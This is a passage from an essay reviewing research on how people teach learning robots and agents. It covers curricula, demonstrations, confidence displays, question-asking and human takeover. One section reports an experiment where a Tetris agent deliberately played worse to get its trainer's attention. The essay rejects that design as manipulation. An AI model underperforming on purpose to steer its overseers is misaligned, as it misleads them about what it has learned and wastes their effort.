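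Milli and Dragan suggest making the person more pedagogic instead of changing the robot. They rank a literal robot with a person who teaches second only to the ideal pair, and unlike the ideal pair, it doesn't do far worse if she stops teaching. The graph experiments suggest an easy way to try this. Before a lesson, the interface could ask the owner to mark what the robot may not know yet. That exercise improved people's teaching of a simulated learner that knew what every place was worth and always planned perfectly. A robot that is still learning what places are worth passes up good routes for other reasons too, so its owner would find it harder to tell what it doesn't know.

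## Ordering tasks and withdrawing help

An owner who has worked out what her robot hasn't learned yet can choose its next example accordingly. She can also start it on an easier task, help with the hard parts, and stop helping once it can manage alone. Tutors do the same for children, and psychologists call it scaffolding.

### What a tutor does for a child

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the term "scaffolding". They observed a tutor helping children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor did the parts that a child could not, so that the child could concentrate on the rest. She first tried telling the child what to do, and used her hands only when words were not enough. She based how much she helped next on how well the child did, so she helped less as the child improved.

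Wood and colleagues describe six things a tutor does, and four of them have a rough counterpart in reinforcement learning:

| What the tutor does | Closest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Gets the child interested | None |
| Simplifies the task | Subtasks, or a start close to the goal |
| Keeps the child working towards the goal | Temporary extra reward for progress |
| Points out what matters | A description of the relevant features |
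| Keeps frustration down | None |
| Demonstrates | Demonstration |

Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the 1976 paper was descriptive, and that educators only later linked it to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. Because it was descriptive, the paper is a good source of ideas for a designer, but not evidence that this way of tutoring works better than another.

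In the garden, the owner could start the robot one tile from the door and move the starting point farther away as the robot improves. She could also reward progress along the path for a while and then stop, but unless she uses potential-based shaping, the robot may learn a policy that is best only while the extra reward lasts. A trainer can also withdraw physical help gradually. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) describes a three-stage curriculum for robots on rough ground, in which the terrain gets harder while the guiding forces get weaker. A robot that has always had this help has never had to recover from a stumble, so its designer should test it without help before training ends.

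A standard agent has no counterpart to motivation or frustration and can keep trying after ten thousand failures. Its designer can therefore leave out anything a human tutor does only to encourage a pupil. But a pupil's frustration also shows the teacher that help is needed. Wood (2021), in *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children*, describes an experiment in which toddlers who knew how to get a cookie out of a transparent tube met others who didn't. The newcomers tried, failed and became frustrated, and by the age of 18 months to two years the children helped each other spontaneously. A robot that shows no frustration when it fails doesn't give its owner that cue.

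### Two examples or seven questions

Suppose the owner wants the robot to carry flowerpots, but only those light enough for its arm. She has lined up 100 pots from lightest to heaviest, and pot 50 is the heaviest it may lift. The robot has to learn only where the single cut-off is, and there are 101 possibilities because it could be between any two neighboring pots or at either end of the row. She needs only two examples, that pot 50 is fine and that pot 51 is too heavy, because no other cut-off fits both.

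A teaching set is a set of examples that only one rule fits. The teaching dimension of a family of rules is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples. For cut-off rules, it is 2, however long the row is. The learner discards every rule that contradicts an example, so it doesn't have to assume pedagogical sampling.

If the robot asks the questions instead, it should start with a pot in the middle, because either answer rules out about half the possibilities. The number left falls from 101 to at most 51, 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, so seven questions are enough. Seven pots picked at random would leave about 22 possibilities on average. In general, according to *A Computational Teaching Theory*, the learner's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n random examples, but halves with each question the learner asks.

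In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people teach a cut-off this efficiently. Thirty-one people arranged photos of everyday objects along a ruler by how easily someone could pick up each object with one hand, and labelled each one graspable or not. They then held up cards to teach a humanlike robot which objects were graspable. The researchers asked them to use as few cards as they felt necessary, and they used about eight on average.

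Nobody started near the boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. Twenty people began with the object they considered most graspable and six with the least graspable. Fourteen worked inwards from both extremes, another 14 mostly went along the row from one end to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. Participants didn't know that the robot was only following movement with its gaze. Because it wasn't learning anything, the study shows how people plan a lesson but not how they adapt one.

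Starting from the extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Pots 50 and 51 weigh almost the same, but one may be tall and blue and the other squat and red. A robot that sees only these two could easily conclude that the rule is about colour. Khan and colleagues model a learner that considers a cut-off on any one of d features and picks at random among the rules that still fit. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is at ½ on one of them. If the two examples are at a and b on that feature, the share of new objects the learner will get wrong is

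error = ((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

The term c is the total distance between the two examples across all irrelevant features. With ten features, it averages 3. Two pots right at the boundary then leave the error at 50%, no better than guessing, while the two ends of the row reduce it to 44%. The best choice is roughly pots 94 and 6. Further examples quickly contradict most rules about irrelevant features, so c shrinks and the best pair moves inwards, first to about pots 82 and 18, then to about 70 and 30. If weight were the only feature, c would be 0 and the boundary pair would be best from the start.

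This explains why 14 people worked inwards, but not why the other 14 went along the row. The gain from the first pair is also small, and most participants said they avoided the boundary because they wanted to start with clear examples, which is a simpler explanation. The model suggests that designers should let the owner say that weight is what matters, since two pots are then enough. She may still need a prompt to pick the right two. In experiments with other concepts, people taught much faster when researchers explained the best strategy to them.

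### Lessons planned by people and by programs

Most household tasks combine several concepts. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2018), online participants planned a curriculum, or sequence of tasks, for a virtual dog. The dog had to learn the command "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects. Participants could choose from 94 other tasks, most of them simpler, such as going to a yellow room. They watched a simulated trainer teach the dog with their curriculum, then revised it at least once. The analysis covers the first and final versions from 80 people.

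After these curricula, the dog needed less feedback to learn the target task than it did without preparation. When the simulated trainer made no mistakes, the dog also needed less feedback in total, including on the preparatory tasks. People's curricula reduced feedback on the target task more than random sequences of tasks did, but required more feedback overall. The random sequences were also shorter, with 2.5 tasks on average compared with 3.4 in people's curricula. Longer random sequences reduced feedback on the target task more than shorter ones, so some of the advantage of people's curricula may come from length alone.

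The tasks people chose are better evidence of skill. In 72.5% of people's curricula, more than half the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8% of random curricula. The dog learned faster from curricula with this focus, both on the target task and overall. Participants also favoured very simple houses that introduced one important concept, along with a few that resembled the target house.

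Peng and colleagues then built this habit into the algorithm. When the dog reached the target task, the algorithm gave a higher starting probability to goals involving the concepts the dog had practised most, so the dog needed less feedback. In effect, the algorithm treated the teacher's choice of earlier tasks as evidence about the target. This worked because every teacher was preparing the dog for the same known target. An owner who gives her robot whatever tasks come up that day would mislead such an algorithm.

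The participants only planned the lessons, and a program gave all the praise and punishment. An owner would have to do both, and her mistakes could cancel the saving. When the simulated trainer gave wrong feedback a fifth of the time, few of the random sequences reduced the total. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, notes that very few researchers had studied how non-experts design curricula.

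A program can also choose the tasks. *Autonomous Task Sequencing for Customized Curriculum Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats this as a separate decision problem, in which the next task depends on what the agent has learned so far. Earlier curricula were mostly made by hand and fixed in advance. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes programs that monitor a learner and look for tasks of intermediate difficulty. It also describes an agent that asked a language model to propose its next task, based on its current state, skills, long-term goals and completed tasks. The agent did better with these tasks than with expert-written curricula. A person may still be the better judge of which final task is worth learning, and some systems divide the work. *Exploring CausalWorld* mentions a platform on which people adjust the difficulty and the algorithm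 handles the rest.

Teachers may need lessons as well, especially when they have to move a heavy robot arm by hand. Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang (2023), in *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots*, gave 14 people a 40-minute curriculum on the arm's joints, its gripper and how to plan a movement. Another 13 people spent 40 minutes building a tower with the arm. The next day, the two groups did not differ significantly in success, speed, smoothness or confidence on four new tasks. The groups were small, and all but one person finished all four tasks, so the test could not have shown much difference in success. Still, the study gives designers no reason to prefer a structured course to free practice.

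### Which demonstration should come next

A teacher who demonstrates also has to decide on an order. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, define the difficulty of a demonstration for an agent as 1 divided by the probability that the agent would choose all the same actions. The teacher then picks the demonstration with the highest value of

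difficulty for the learner / difficulty for the teacher

Suppose the owner could show the robot one of three walks, each three steps long. On the path the robot already knows, she and the robot would each choose every step with a probability of 0.9, so the ratio is 1. On the way round the pond, her probability is 0.9 per step and the robot's is 0.3, so the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The third walk is a clumsy detour that either of them would choose with a probability of 0.3 per step, so its ratio is also 1. She should show the robot the way round the pond, which is natural for her and unfamiliar to the robot.

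Yengera and colleagues prove that, for two common ways of learning from demonstrations, learners progress faster when a demonstration is easier for the teacher and harder for the learner. The proofs assume that each lesson changes the learner only slightly, and one proof is approximate. In a simulated driving task, learners improved faster with demonstrations chosen this way than with demonstrations in random order. The method still worked when the teacher checked the learner's policy only occasionally.

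No people took part in these experiments. The simulated teacher could compute every probability, or estimate it by testing the learner in every situation. A person could never do either, but a human teacher can follow a rough version of the rule by demonstrating something she finds easy and has just seen the robot get wrong.

This advice seems to conflict with starting on easy tasks, but a demonstration supplies the right action at every step, so the robot can learn from a walk it would never have managed alone. A robot that has to find the way by trial and error may learn nothing from a task that is too hard.

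### When easy-to-hard order helps

Image classifiers, like robots that copy demonstrations, train on examples that come with the right answer. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 classifiers to test whether the order of the examples matters. They started networks on the easiest images, the hardest or a random selection, then gradually added the rest. With normal training times, none of the three orders did significantly better than ordinary training on all the images at once. The best of the 180 schedules they tried for each order looked better only until they compared it with the best of 180 ordinary training runs.

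One likely reason is that networks already learn easy images first. Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learned the images in much the same order even when nobody arranged them. The network also sees each hard image many times, always with its label, so it can still learn from the image later if it can't at first.

Starting with easy images did help when training was cut to a tenth of the usual steps or less, and when many labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the benefit came partly from avoiding bad data, since the best schedules at two of the noise levels effectively never used the mislabelled images. Wu and colleagues caution against applying their results to tasks unlike the ones they tested, and reinforcement learning is very different from those tasks.

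Suppose a fence keeps the garden robot on its path, so it can only move forward or back. It gets a reward only at the door, and each attempt ends after six moves. From the usual start, six steps away, a robot that moves at random succeeds on average once in 64 attempts. It learns nothing from the other 63. If the owner starts it one step from the door, it succeeds in 44 of 64 attempts on average. Once it knows what to do there, she moves the start back one step, and so on. As long as the robot remembers the later steps, its chance of success at each new start is at least one half.

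The same reasoning applies to language models that learn from problems with checkable answers. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm rewards each answer according to how much better it is than the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from. With eight answers per problem, a model produces a mix of right and wrong answers only 8% of the time on a problem it solves 1% of the time, compared with 99% of the time on a problem it solves half the time.

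Several training recipes from 2025 onwards therefore leave out problems that the model always or never solves. In 2024, before training on checkable problems became widespread, *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* judged curricula less promising for language models than for reinforcement learning, though perhaps not for language models that act as agents. The calculation only supports choosing problems of medium difficulty and updating the choice as the model improves. It doesn't show that a model trained from easy to hard will end up better than one trained for longer on a mixture.

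### Forgetting earlier lessons

A curriculum that moves on to harder tasks gives the learner time to forget the easy ones. People forget quickly; one participant in the robot-arm study had forgotten most of the course by the next day. People remember more when they spread their reviews over several days than when they cram, and the best gap between reviews depends on how long they need to remember the material.

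These schedules don't carry over directly to neural networks. A network forgets when learning something new changes the internal numbers, or weights, that earlier learning set, not while it is switched off. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. An agent that stores what it learns in a plain table is much less vulnerable, because the entries are separate.

Suppose the robot rates each place by adding a weight for greenery and a weight for flowers, both of which start at 0. Its owner teaches it that the flowerbed, which has both, is worth −1. The robot changes the two weights equally, so each becomes −0.5. She then spends a week teaching it that the lawn, which is green but has no flowers, is worth 0. The weight for greenery returns to 0, so the robot now rates the flowerbed at −0.5 and has lost half of the first lesson. If she had kept alternating between the two lessons,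 the weights would have settled at 0 for greenery and −1 for flowers, and both ratings would be right.

Mixing old lessons with new ones can therefore help a network, as reviews help people, but the designer should schedule the reviews by how much the network has changed rather than how much time has passed. A simple precaution is to keep the easy tasks when adding harder ones, as Wu and colleagues did with their images. Another is to retest old tasks regularly. The simulated teacher in Yengera and colleagues' driving experiment detected when a learner got worse at a task it had mastered, and went back to that task.

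The owner doesn't have to repeat the lessons, because a robot can store them and practise overnight. But it also needs a way to delete them. If she digs up the flowerbed and plants a new one by the fence, a robot that keeps rehearsing last year's lessons will still avoid the patch of lawn where the old one was.

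## Showing the teacher what the agent has learned, and asking for help

After digging up the flowerbed, the owner sees her robot drive around the spot where the flowers were. The robot may still be avoiding the flowers, or it may have been going that way anyway. She has to guess which is true to decide what to teach it next. Teachers often misjudge what human pupils have learned, and an agent gives them fewer clues. A designer can make guessing easier by showing what the agent has learned, and can also let the agent ask for help.

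### What teachers get wrong

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, asked whether one-to-one tutors can tell what a pupil has understood. In 2004 the same three researchers reported that student tutors overestimated how much their pupils had understood correctly and underestimated how much they had misunderstood. Experience helps a little, since professional teachers are better at judging whether a pupil knows a lot or a little about a subject. Pupils' answers to "Do you understand?" are often misleading, and the quality of their questions is a poor guide to what they know.

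Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, trace such failures to the teacher's picture of the learner. Adults in their experiment failed to get a simple lesson across to newcomers, yet were highly confident they had taught it well. The researchers compared these lessons with a formal model of a rational teacher and found that the examples were good, but they didn't rule out other explanations that a newcomer would find plausible.

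The owner could make the same mistake with her flowerpots. She knows that colour doesn't matter, so it never occurs to her that the robot may not have eliminated a rule about colour. Choosing examples more carefully won't help until she finds out which other rules the robot hasn't eliminated.

Teachers can also be wrong about whether their teaching had any effect. According to Brandl and colleagues, three-year-olds who have taught another child a game tend to treat having taught it as evidence that the other child learned it, while four- and five-year-olds pay more attention to how the other child plays. Adults can make a subtler version of this error. In the six experiments of *Causal illusions in the classroom*, people who often saw pupils do well concluded that an ineffective teaching method worked. Suppose the robot improves on eight days out of ten through its own trial and error, whether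 or not the owner gives it feedback. If she teaches it most days, she'll often see it improve after her lessons and conclude that they caused the improvement. To find out whether they did, she would have to compare those days with the ones on which she left it alone.

### Why an agent is harder to read than a pupil

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions that it doesn't currently rate highest. Suppose the garden robot knows the path perfectly but picks some other move one step in ten, in case there is a better way. It then completes the six steps without deviating only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. An owner who sees it turn into the flowers can't tell whether it is exploring or has forgotten the path, so she may repeat a lesson it has already learned.

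Learning can also be invisible for a while and then appear all at once. Suppose a robot rates each action only by the immediate feedback it expects, and gives driving into the garden 0.6 and taking the path 0.2. The owner scolds it with −1 each time it drives into the garden. With a learning rate of 0.1, the garden's rating falls to 0.44, then 0.30, then 0.17. The robot keeps choosing the garden after the first two scoldings and switches to the path after the third. Each scolding lowered the rating by about the same amount, but the owner sees no change until the third and may conclude that it was better timed or sterner.

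If the agent uses a neural network, a lesson can also change its behaviour in places where the teacher isn't looking. The owner may teach the robot to stop crossing the flowerbed in front of the house and not notice that it has also stopped crossing the lawn at the back.

### What people infer from watching

Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied people's mental models of machines for decades, and errors in these models can do harm. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read files on the project's ignore list, and so sends sensitive data to an outside company. They also warn that studies of mental models are hard to compare. Some researchers interview people, others ask them to draw the system or predict what it will do, and each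 method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked people what they thought was going on in a learning agent. They first interviewed nine people who watched a Q-learning agent find its way across a frozen lake. They then gave a questionnaire to the 34 people whose ideas for helping the cleaning robot and the robot arm were described earlier. After each of six videos, these participants described the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned, for a total of 816 answers.

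People followed the robots' overall progress well. They estimated that each robot had learned more in the late videos than in the early ones, and they noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the arm faster later. Following progress would be harder at home, because the videos condensed the cleaning robot's 10,000 attempts into 94 seconds. An owner would see the attempts one at a time, with long stretches in which nothing seemed to change.

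The explanations were less reliable. Some people thought the early wandering was random or showed a lack of knowledge. Others thought the cleaning robot was mapping the room, or that the robot arm was testing how far it could reach, although neither robot's learning algorithm makes such plans. One interviewee inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward did not include safety. The questionnaire participants had read an introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of what each robot was rewarded for, yet Hilpert and colleagues counted only eight cases of anyone explicitly mentioning machine learning or reinforcement learning.

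An owner will probably leave the robot alone if they think it is mapping the yard, and step in if they think it is lost. The study couldn't test this because participants had no way to intervene. It also didn't score individual explanations as right or wrong. Participants rated all four topics as relevant to the robot's learning at every stage, which suggests that a display should cover all four.

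### Displaying confidence and intentions

The robot could signal what it is about to do and how sure it is. Thomaz and Breazeal tested this in Sophie's Kitchen by having Sophie look at the objects she was considering before she acted. If she looked at several, she had no clear favourite. With this signal, people gave more guidance when Sophie was undecided and less when she didn't need it. The garden robot could turn its wheels towards the next tile and pause, or project its planned route onto the ground, so the owner could object before it reached the flowers. It could also have a light for "just trying something", so she wouldn't mistake exploration for forgetting.

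A confidence display is useful only if the robot's confidence is accurate. A robot that shows 90% for every move, like a pupil who always claims to understand, doesn't show its owner where it needs help. The designer can use recorded sessions to check whether the confidence is accurate. The owner should approve of about nine in ten of the moves the robot made with 90% confidence.

Even a well-calibrated confidence number doesn't tell teachers which rules the agent is still considering. If they overlook explanations that newcomers find plausible, as the adults did in *When teaching breaks down*, learning that the robot is 60% sure won't help them much. A robot that displays "either nothing over 5 kilos, or nothing red" shows the owner which pot to hold up next. This display would be easy to build for an agent that keeps a list of possible rules, but much harder for a neural network, which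 has no such list.

Slowing the agent down is a cruder option. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), people trained an agent to play Tetris. Each action was the placement of a whole piece, and the trainer could judge it while the next piece fell, so the algorithm didn't have to guess which action a key press referred to. No one trained a faster version, so the experiment doesn't show how much the slow pace helped. A household robot would probably only need to slow down where it is unsure or a mistake would be serious. Breaks may also help people notice things. In the interviews by Hilpert and colleagues, people who watched six short clips made about three times as many comments as those who watched two long videos, but there were only nine participants.

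### Comparing the old and new behaviour

A teacher who wants to know whether her feedback helped could watch the agent before and after the change, but it is hard to decide which situation to watch it in. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this problem in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 online participants. An agent moved around a grid where a blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. Stepping into lava lost it 3 points, and each step lost it 0.1. In each of five rounds, participants reviewed the agent's latest attempt and replaced the moves they disagreed with. The system then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

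One group was told only that the agent had changed, and had to keep the new version. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. Some compared the versions on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Participants were told that an update could make the agent worse. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised the average score over 18 different boards.

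When an update made the agent worse overall, people who watched it on the corrected board chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. People also rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who asked users which replay they found more revealing could easily pick the one that leads them to accept more harmful updates.

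The more successful display would be hard to copy in practice. Solomon and colleagues used the true point values to find the board with the largest difference in score. A real agent doesn't know these, because it is still trying to learn what its owner values. A designer could instead look for situations in which the old and new versions act most differently. This doesn't require knowing the owner's values, but the experiment didn't test it.

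Showing only the board with the largest difference can also mislead the owner. Suppose the new version is 1 point better on 17 boards and 5 points worse on one other. It is 12 points better in total, but the owner would see only the board where it does worse and would probably reject it. Also showing her a typical board, or telling her how many boards each version wins, would reduce this risk.

### Updating at once or in batches

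A side-by-side comparison requires a distinct old version of the robot. The previous day's version works if the robot updates overnight. But when the robot updates after every button press, each version differs only slightly from the last, so its designer must decide which ones to save.

With nightly updates, the owner gets no response while she is teaching. If the robot takes the same wrong turn five times in an afternoon, she may scold it five times, although the first scolding was enough to make her point. A sign reader that keeps a running total would count all five, and if she changed her mind, she would have to praise the robot five times to undo them.

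Dallas and colleagues place teachable robots on a scale by how often they update: never, once after all the teaching, at intervals during a session, or continuously. None of the 20 papers they reviewed had a purely continuous learner, though some systems combined continuous learning with occasional human feedback. In one of the papers, a robot that collected all its demonstrations before learning took longer to train, required more mental effort from teachers, and received more redundant demonstrations than robots that learned between demonstrations. But those other robots also requested demonstrations, so we can't tell whether seeing the robot's progress or receiving its requests helped teachers more.

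Continuous updates may not be visible to the teacher either. Dallas and colleagues point out that she notices learning only when the behaviour visibly changes, which in the scolding example was only after the third scolding. An acknowledgement, such as a tone that means "recorded, and I'll use it tonight", would tell her that she doesn't need to repeat herself and when the agent will learn from her feedback.

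Some robots make small adjustments during the session and a larger update afterwards. Teachers understand the robot better if the interface shows both processes, but they have more to attend to. Hiding the processes makes teaching easier and leads people to think they are dealing with a single, simpler learner. It would make sense for the garden robot to apply small adjustments at once and ask its owner to approve the nightly update, because the update is more likely to change its behaviour in places she hasn't seen.

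### Misbehaving to get attention

Teachers' attention fades, and Knox and colleagues ran two experiments on how to keep it. Students trained a Tetris agent that used TAMER, so it normally chose the placement it predicted the student would rate highest.

The first experiment tested whether people teach differently when they know that they are teaching. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, but the agent learned from both groups. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured "no difference" over "a difference" by more than four to one. The researchers had been divided over whether teachers would stop giving feedback once the agent played well enough or would pay more attention than critics, but neither happened to a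 noticeable degree.

Knox and colleagues conclude that designers have no reason to deceive people about their role. This is hard to reconcile with Sophie's Kitchen, where people gave more feedback over time, apparently because they thought it was working. The instructions may explain the difference. The researchers told both groups in the Tetris study to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, so people's beliefs had little chance to affect how much feedback they gave. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to press a key only when they felt it was necessary.

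That experiment tested an agent that played worse when its trainer became less attentive. The agent calculated how often the trainer had recently given feedback, weighting each placement five times as heavily as the one before it. After a long run of placements with feedback, a single placement without it cut this frequency from 1 to 0.2, and one more with feedback raised it to 0.84. The lower the frequency, the more likely the agent was to choose a placement it rated second-best, mediocre or even worst. Thirty people trained this agent. Another 30 trained agents that played worse on a schedule copied from someone in the first group, so their own attention had no influence on it. The remaining 19 trained an agent that always played as well as it could.

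Over the whole sample, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The agents that misbehaved also learned less. When the researchers tested every agent at its best, those from the two misbehaving groups cleared significantly fewer lines than those that had never misbehaved.

The evidence that misbehaviour attracts attention comes from a second analysis, which included only people who had trained their agents successfully. Failed trainers were excluded because a trainer can't notice an agent playing worse on purpose if it never plays well. People whose agents reacted to their attention gave feedback most often, but the difference from the group with the well-behaved agent was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The analysis also kept 16 of the 19 people with the well-behaved agent but only 10 from each of the other groups, partly because a failed trainer's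 matched partner had to be dropped too. If people who succeed with a difficult agent are unusually attentive, they would give more feedback whether or not the agent misbehaved. Even among these successful trainers, the extra feedback brought no clear gain in performance. Knox and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback may have taught the agent to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, which is little use to an agent looking for the best, or that frustrated trainers gave worse feedback.

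The case for letting an agent manipulate its teacher would be weak even if manipulation worked better. A misplaced Tetris piece does no harm, but a robot that drives into the roses to get noticed damages them. It also misleads its owner about what it has learned, which she already tends to misjudge. If she then praises it for returning to the path, she may also start another positive reward cycle. Knox and colleagues themselves say that an agent shouldn't always use this power, because it demands effort from the teacher, and suggest that the agent could call on her only when it lacks confidence. It can do that openly by asking a question.

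### When to ask

In the earlier example, crossing the grass gains the robot 1 point if the grass is allowed and loses it 3 if it isn't. A robot that considers it 67% likely that grass is allowed keeps off and gains nothing. Suppose that it can ask the owner, who answers correctly 95% of the time, and that it does what she says. Its average gain is then

⅔ × 0.95 × 1 − ⅓ × 0.05 × 3 ≈ 0.58

So the robot should ask if interrupting her loses less than 0.58 points. Asking early may also help because the robot can use the answer on later walks. Once the robot is 98% sure that grass is allowed, it crosses without asking and gains 0.92 on average, and asking would add less than 0.01. But if ruining the grass lost 30 points instead of 3, asking would add 0.52 even at 98%. Asking whether she prefers the left or right side of a wide path adds nothing if she doesn't care, even if the robot has no idea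 which she prefers.

Many methods of active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, are based only on the learner's uncertainty. This calculation also depends on how serious a mistake would be. However, a robot that uses it never asks for help when it is confident but wrong. The owner can correct such an error only if she can see what the robot believes, so she still needs the displays even when the robot can ask questions.

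People's patience is limited too. In a 2010 experiment by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 24 people taught simple concepts to a humanoid robot, Simon. In one version Simon asked a question at every turn, in another only under certain conditions, and in a third only when the teacher invited questions. People preferred all three to a version that never asked, and Simon learned better with them. But in a 2014 review of interactive machine learning, Amershi and colleagues report that people found the constant questions unbalanced and annoying, and that some stopped thinking or lost track of what they had taught. Such inattention is worse than annoyance, because a teacher who only answers questions no longer plans the lesson or notices what the robot has failed to ask about.

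This suggests that the garden robot should save its less urgent questions for when the owner presses an "any questions?" button, and interrupt her only when it is about to do something that could cause serious damage.

### Questions that people can answer

The most informative question in theory is often the hardest for a person to answer. When the robot searches for the heaviest pot it may lift, its last questions are about pots close to the limit, and the owner may be unable to tell these apart. If she is right only 60% of the time, her answer gives about 0.03 bits of information, compared with one bit from a perfect teacher.

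An easier question can therefore be more informative even if it divides the possibilities less evenly. Suppose the robot has learned that the flowerbed is off-limits, but not whether the grass and the vegetable patch are. That leaves four possible rules, to which it assigns equal probability. It could show the owner two long walks that differ in several small ways and ask which is better. The first walk is better under two of the rules and the second is better under the other two, so a correct answer would provide one bit, the most that a question with two possible answers can provide. Or it could ask, "Is everything except the flowerbed allowed?" The answer is yes under only one of the four rules, so a correct answer would provide 0.81 bits on average.

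Now assume that she gets the comparison right 70% of the time and the plain question 95% of the time. The information she provides on average is the uncertainty about what she will say, minus the part of it that is due to her mistakes:

comparison: 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits

plain question: 0.85 − 0.29 = 0.56 bits

The plain question is almost five times as informative as the comparison. If she answers yes, the probability that only the flowerbed is off-limits rises from 25% to 86%, whereas her answer to the comparison only makes it 70% likely that the correct rule is one of a particular pair. She would have to get about 91% of comparisons right for them to be equally informative.

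These accuracies are assumptions, but there is evidence that some kinds of question take more effort than others. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds with 144 people. Half of them taught a simulated spacecraft to land, and the other half captioned photos. While they answered, they also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions indicated that the question was taking up more of their attention. In the garden, the four kinds of question would look like this:

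| What the robot asks the owner to do | Possible answers for a six-step walk |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate a walk | 4⁶ = 4,096 |
| Call a walk good or bad | 2 |
| Pick the better of two walks | 2 |
| Mark the best stretch of a walk | 21 |

Marking the best stretch was the most demanding and least usable in both tasks. Demonstrating and judging good or bad were the least demanding, even though demonstrating allows by far the most possible answers and Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to rise with that number. A likely reason is that people can demonstrate a landing without analysing it, but to mark the best stretch they have to work out what made it succeed. The study did not measure how much an agent would learn from the answers. The demonstrations also needed only four controls, and they would take more effort with a robot arm.

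A robot can also ask about the rule itself. In 2012 Cakmak and Thomaz distinguished three kinds of question for a robot learner: asking whether an example is right, asking for a demonstration, and asking whether some feature matters. They found that people learning a skill from another person mostly ask about features. In the flowerpot example with ten possible features, "Which property matters?" gives the robot 3.3 bits of information if the owner answers correctly, more than three perfect yes-or-no answers would, and she can answer it without lifting a pot. However, the robot must be able to understand the answer, and a clever question may lead her to overestimate what else it knows.

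The owner should be able to answer "I can't tell" to any question the robot asks. Suppose she gets 70% of the comparisons right because she knows the answer to 40% of them and guesses the rest. If she can skip the ones she would guess, each comparison provides 0.4 bits of information on average instead of 0.12. This works only if she knows when she is guessing, and the teachers' confidence in the experiment by Aboody and colleagues suggests that people don't always know.

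## Letting people take over while the agent acts

A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure may still drive into the roses when it is sure of its route, so its owner needs a way to step in. She could use a joystick to steer it back to the path, then let go. This protects the roses and gives the robot something to learn from. Her steering shows how to recover from a mistake, and the moment she took over suggests that something had gone wrong. The robot learns from the rest of the drive by ordinary trial and error. Algorithms differ in how much of this information they use, and they have to allow for people taking over late and often steering badly.

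### From labelling to taking over

Suppose a robot that only copies demonstrations has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step, and never gets back because nobody has shown it how. On a 100-step walk, it will spend 37 steps off the path on average. On a 200-step walk, it will spend 114, about three times as many. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) puts the worst case at T²ε extra mistakes, where T is the number of steps and ε (epsilon) is the error rate in the situations the teacher demonstrated.

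Their algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), lets the robot act and asks the expert which action she would have taken in each state it visits. It adds her answers to the demonstrations, retrains the robot to copy the whole collection, and repeats. The robot therefore also learns what to do in the places where its own mistakes take it. The worst-case loss falls to about u·T·ε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the states the robot itself visits and u is the most steps it can lose through one wrong action if the expert acts from then on. If the owner could always get the robot back on the path within three steps, it would lose about three steps in 100. If one wrong turn can end in the pond, u may be as large as the rest of the walk, and the guarantee is hardly better than before.

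DAgger asks an expert for the right action at each step, which is easy for a program to give but awkward for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds, and in the simplest version of DAgger it doesn't respond to them at all. In another version, the robot carries out either the person's action or its own, chosen at each step by a weighted coin toss. The controls then seem to lag, and people may overcorrect, like pilots who make an aircraft swing back and forth by trying to steady it.

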